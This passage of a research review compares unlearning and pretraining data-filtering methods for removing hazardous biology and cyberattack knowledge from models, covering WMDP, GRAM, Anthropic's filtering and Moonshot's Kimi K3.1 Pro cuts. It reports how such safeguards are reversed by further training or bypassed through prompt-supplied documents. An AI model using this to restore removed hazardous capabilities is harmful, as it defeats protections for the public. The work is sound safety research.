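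The team's own method has two stages. The first raises the error on aquarium fish while protecting the distant classes. The second retrains the model on the other fish, but removes from each update the part that would undo the forgetting. It left accuracy at 2.3% on aquarium fish and 78.2% on the other fish. So strong overlap does not always mean heavy damage, although the castle and dog results for image generators might suggest it does. The method needs labelled examples of the neighbours, which are easy to collect for fish. In biology, Li and colleagues avoided text on neighbouring topics because it could reteach the hazardous knowledge.

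Cheng and colleagues then ran the same methods on a text classifier that labels sentences as toxic or normal. They had deliberately trained it to label every sentence about LGBTQ groups normal, and unlearning had to undo this for the toxic ones. In the table, low accuracy is better in the "forget" columns and high accuracy is better in the "neighbours" columns. For the text task, the forget column measures how often the model still labels the toxic sentences normal, and the neighbours are non-toxic sentences about the same groups.

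| Method | Fish, forget (%) | Fish, neighbours (%) | Text, forget (%) | Text, neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 90.0 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 95.5 |
| SCRUB | 7.0 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 90.7 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 12.4 | 57.6 |
| GDR | 8.7 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 83.9 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 39.5 | 64.6 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 14.3 | 85.9 |

SCRUB was good at removing the fish but bad at removing the text. GDR ruined recognition of the other fish but did fairly well on both parts of the text task. Across all ten methods, the correlation between the two forgetting rankings is about 0.5, which is not statistically significant. The two-stage method did well on both tasks, but its designers built it for this kind of overlap.

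### From pictures to facts

The text task is closer to language-model unlearning than a task with pictures of churches, but it still involves a choice between two labels, whereas the target in WMDP is factual knowledge. A detector can find nudity in a picture, but inspecting a language model's answers can miss knowledge the model still has, because it may use a fact to reach a conclusion without stating it.

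Image generators process the prompt in a separate component from the one that generates the image. S-GRACE and HiRM change only the prompt component, so they can stop a prompt from producing an image that the model is still able to generate. A language model uses the same network to process the question and produce the answer, so success with these methods gives little reason to expect similar success in a language model.

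HiRM went in the other direction, adapting RMU, a method developed for hazardous text, to image models. Lee and colleagues first tried pushing activations in an early layer of the prompt reader toward random directions. This cut the nudity rate on a subset of I2P from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the model's other pictures also matched their prompts much less closely, with scores falling from 0.310 to 0.187 on a standard scale. The team got better results by changing the early layer to steer the activations in the last one. RMU had mostly preserved general ability in language models, but it did not do the same in image models until the team redesigned it.

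Failures seem to carry over from image models to language models better than rankings of unlearning methods do. Methods that remove an object when a prompt names it often fail when the prompt only describes it. Similarly, Paul and colleagues found that language models forgot scientific claims mainly on the questions used for unlearning. Hazardous biology, like nudity, is also hard to define precisely. Image tests can therefore suggest what to check in a language model, such as indirect wording and the concepts most closely related to the target. They are a poor basis for choosing an unlearning method for hazardous text, since they do not reliably identify the best method even for another kind of image.

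## Removal before or during pretraining, from test subjects to released models

Most of the methods discussed so far try to remove knowledge from a finished model. A developer who controls training can act earlier, either by leaving out the text that contains the knowledge (data filtering) or by making the model store what it learns from that text in parts that can later be switched off. Researchers have tried this on children's stories, encyclopedia articles and virology papers, and at least one company has done something similar with a model it released. The same basic idea has therefore been applied to material ranging from harmless to close to a real hazard.

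### Confining biology to a removable part

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a few units in every layer for the subject to be removed. Text labelled as being about that subject changes only the reserved weights. The developer switches those weights off during training on text labelled as safe, so the model learns to work without them. Text without a clear label can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

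The method is meant to cope with missing labels, which are a serious problem for filtering because the model trains on any dangerous document the filter misses. To test it, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the subject to remove, and hid the labels of some Spanish stories. Whenever labels were missing, masking removed more Spanish than filtering, but it also left the model somewhat worse at English. The unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights, apparently because those weights had already specialized in Spanish.

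Shilov and colleagues then compared masking with two filters as ways to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the same size and source that Wybitul and colleagues used to study overlap. The weak filter dropped only articles classified as biology, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of error on the other articles, the masked model had higher error on biology than either filtered model. Masking needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

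When retrained on biology text, the model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens to return to the ordinary model's error on biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. So for this harmless subject, models kept from learning the material needed about seven times as much text to reach that error as the model that had it removed afterwards.

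### Stories, Lisp and three dual-use subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), on both harmless and dual-use subjects. Dual-use subjects have beneficial and dangerous applications. In every layer, GRAM adds a small module for each subject next to the main block, called the core. If $h$ is the input, $E_1$ the core and $E_2, \ldots, E_N$ the modules, the output is

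$$E_1(h) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. To remove virology, the developer turns its module off. The same model can still serve a vaccine laboratory with the module on.

Roland and colleagues measure knowledge by how well a model predicts text on a subject. They first record how an ordinary model's error $L$ falls with the number of training steps $s$, and fit the curve $L(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$. If another model ends with error $\ell$ and the ordinary model ends with error $\ell_0$, the compute ratio is

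$$\frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}.$$

A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts the subject's text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training, not that 60% of the knowledge is left. With the made-up values $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an error just 5% above the ordinary model's gives a ratio of $1.05^{-10} \approx 0.61$.

The harmless test used about two million children's stories written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, were the removable subjects. The table compares GRAM with filtering, LoRA branches and MaxEnt. "LoRA branches" trains a core model without the four topics, then adds a small LoRA adapter for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a finished model's predictions on the forget text as uncertain as possible.

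| Method | Core stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

For the realistic test, the team trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. As the results on the stories had predicted, MaxEnt failed because further training reversed most of its effect, and GRAM came close to matching filtering.

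The stories were less useful for choosing between GRAM and the LoRA branches. On the stories, the LoRA branches removed more but did noticeably worse on the core. On the realistic subjects, the two methods performed about equally. The amount of text may explain the change, since the four subjects made up only 1% of the realistic data but about 8% of the stories, if the topics were equally common. The team also used the stories to screen out another method, DEMix, which did so badly that they left it out of the realistic test. That was probably sensible, but it means nobody knows whether DEMix would have failed there too.

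**Lisp as a control.** Lisp is the only harmless subject of the four. Roland and colleagues chose it to represent a niche or private body of code. They tested it with the same models, measure and amount of text as the three dual-use subjects, so the comparison is unusually well matched. They report most results as averages over subjects and do not describe Lisp as an exception. When they gradually turned up each module, the ratio for its subject rose to about 1 for all four, while the core's performance stayed the same.

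The method worked on both kinds of subject, but its best settings for Lisp were somewhat different. With GRAM, the team sampled Lisp text at four times its normal rate and the other subjects at three times. With the LoRA branches, they doubled the rate for Lisp and left the others unchanged. A developer who had tuned either method on Lisp alone would have trained too heavily on the dual-use text. With GRAM, this would probably also have left more dual-use knowledge in the core, because half of the batches on each subject update the core too.

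The dual-use subjects are also much broader than the hazards they represent. The virology module is trained on virology papers in general, including work useful to hospitals. Higher error on these papers shows that the model predicts virology text less accurately, which may have little to do with whether it could help someone make a weapon.

**Missing labels.** The advantage that Shilov and colleagues found with Spanish also appeared when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. The removed subjects had a ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, while core performance was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering. Roland and colleagues had to change the sizes of GRAM's modules to get good results in this test. Even so, two related methods showed the same advantage, one on a harmless language and the other on a mix of mostly dual-use subjects.

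### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the realistic test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects but not on the rest, and GRAM followed the same pattern. The team suspects that small models mostly learn general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while larger models also learn more of the specialist content, which is missing from the filtered data.

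*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found similar evidence with a harmless subject, medicine. It removed small pieces of medical text rather than whole documents, and the filtering had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on the filtered text needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine as well as one trained on unfiltered text.

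The GRAM team's size comparison reported only models that kept virology, so the trend is an average over removing cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

The recovery checks also became relatively weaker as the models grew. The team used about 0.52 million tokens of further training text per subject at every model size. That was about 22% of the text on each subject in the ordinary model's training data for the smallest model, but only 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent increase in resistance therefore comes from the design of the test.

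The compute ratio compares each filtered model with an ordinary one of the same size, so a falling ratio also doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Both kinds of model may improve with size, with the ordinary ones improving faster, so the absolute danger from filtered models could rise while the ratio falls.

### Filtering out text on biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions to test data filtering. They trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. Their filters flag any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178.

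Both main filters removed every flagged document from the web text, roughly 34.5 million of about 410 million documents (8.42%). In the second phase, the strong filter also removed everything flagged, 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter sent flagged documents to a trained classifier and removed only those the classifier also labeled as related to biological threats, 4.96% of the total. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

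The table shows accuracy, and guessing should give 25% on the three biology tests. The "cleaned" column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

| Model | All biology questions (%) | Cleaned (%) | Fill-in format (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

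In the fill-in format, the strong filter reduced accuracy to chance. On the cleaned multiple-choice questions, the strong filter removed only about 42% of the accuracy above chance, and the weak filter about half. The unfiltered model was not very accurate, so the filters had limited knowledge to keep out.

General knowledge held up well. The team scored high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. The loss of introductory virology after RMU suggests that these two are the ordinary subjects filtering is most likely to damage.

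The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biology text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly weakened circuit breaking. Filtering also lasted longer in Shilov and colleagues' test on a harmless stand-in, about seven times as long as RMU. The two ratios aren't comparable because the models, safeguards and measures all differed.

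Models trained on filtered data can still use a passage placed in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to filtering largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the test also included further training. The weakness could be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company could give trusted users access to a separate library of sensitive documents.

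Filtering may work less well on behavior than on facts. Other teams have filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can produce insults or agree to a harmful request without specialist knowledge. If they are right, removing school physics would be a better stand-in for removing virology than removing insults, even though insults are closer to what most people call harmful.

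### A keyword list from the test's own sources

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter's list of terms from the WMDP biology forget set, a collection of 24,453 papers that includes those on which the test questions were based. They used a language model to extract scientific terms from these papers and kept the terms that were relatively rare in general biology papers. The filter was therefore well suited to removing text about the topics the team later tested, so the test results could overstate how well the same approach would work on dangerous knowledge outside that collection.

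According to the main text, the terms came from all 24,453 papers, but according to an appendix, they came from 15,231. If the appendix is right, some questions probably come from papers that contributed no terms. Comparing the filtered models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on the rest would show how much the overlap matters. But Li and colleagues have not published which question came from which paper, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

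There is some evidence that the list works on text other than the papers used to make it. In the team's evaluation, it flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The list also includes terms as broad as "coronaviruses", "memory b cells" and "inactivated vaccine", so it would flag a great deal of virology and immunology from any source.

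The 98% figure says little about ordinary web pages, however. Almost all of the threat-related documents in the evaluation were papers from the same collection or rewritten versions of them. The rest were web pages that the keyword list had already flagged before another model labelled them. The list could not miss any of these, and the published numbers fit this. It caught 98.02% of the papers and rewritten versions. If it caught all 1,027 web pages as well, the combined figure would be

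$$\frac{0.9802 \times 9{,}782 + 1{,}027}{10{,}809} \approx 98.2\%,$$

which matches the 98.21% that the team reports. A dangerous page written in everyday language, with none of the listed terms, would not have appeared in the evaluation at all.

The overlap probably matters less for comparing filtering with unlearning, because Li and colleagues' version of RMU also trains on the papers the questions are based on. It matters more for a developer who wants to know how much dangerous knowledge a filtered model has. New questions from papers outside the collection would be a fairer test.

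### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic has published its own experiment, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without the documents that a classifier judged harmful. Filtering cut accuracy on the "harmful-capabilities evaluation" from 33.7% to 30.8%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction, measured relative to guessing:

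$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

The calculation is correct, but the drop is only 2.9 percentage points, and the unfiltered model already scored close to chance. The evaluation is also another stand-in, despite its name, because it consists of WMDP questions. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 46% of the accuracy above chance on the full set of biology questions. The two experiments used different models, filters and questions, so the results don't show which filter is better.

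Anthropic's comparison of classifiers is an example of a stand-in failing to predict a result. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write answers to WMDP questions and to ordinary science questions, then checked how well each classifier separated the two. A classifier based on instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents flagged.) A smaller classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when the team added the instruction-based classifier as a second step after the smaller one, the pretrained model's WMDP score rose slightly instead of falling. The team thinks the synthetic answers may have been too unlike real pretraining documents.

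The researchers chose to filter with the smaller classifier alone, and found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, prose or code at the chosen setting. Results for mathematics were noisier across settings. They used WMDP both to help choose the filter and to measure its success, so the final score may somewhat overstate how well the filter works. The report does not give the size of the model or the share of documents removed, and it leaves testing the model's resistance to further training for future work.

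It still gives more detail than was usual at the time. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data for safety, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had judged the result. In a separate post, O'Brien and colleagues cited OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as an example.

### Cutting hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

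The Chinese company Moonshot AI has reported a result much closer to a real hazard. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by November 4. Because anyone could then download the model, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

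| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |

The test requires a model to complete a task from start to finish, which WMDP's multiple-choice questions do not. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has three attempts to produce a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The uncut version allows a direct comparison, much like the pairs of models in the filtering experiments.

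Removing the data had a limited effect. Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. Removing the data reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about one sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters if the hardest tasks are also the most dangerous. But the model people can download still solves about four out of five tasks.

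One reason may be that Moonshot removed the data only from stages after pretraining. Maier explains that the company cut security material from mid-training, a phase between pretraining and the final training, and cut security tasks from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The new model builds on Kimi K3, so anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining could remain. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models never saw most of the flagged text at any stage.

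Another likely reason is that hacking skills overlap with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a difficult bug has much of the skill needed to exploit one, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks. GRAM's cybersecurity result would have been a poor guide because it measured how well a model predicted research papers on security, networks and operating systems. A model could become much worse at that and still write a working exploit from its general knowledge of code.

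The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 was far behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Outsiders could also run the benchmark on the released K3.1 Pro, but they could not confirm the effect of the cuts without the uncut version, which Moonshot did not release.

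Neither company's reported results include both a stand-in score and a score on a more realistic test. Anthropic gives WMDP scores but no measure of practical help with weapons, while the accounts by Constantin and Maier give Moonshot's exploit scores but no WMDP scores. Moonshot could make this comparison possible by testing both versions of its model on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.
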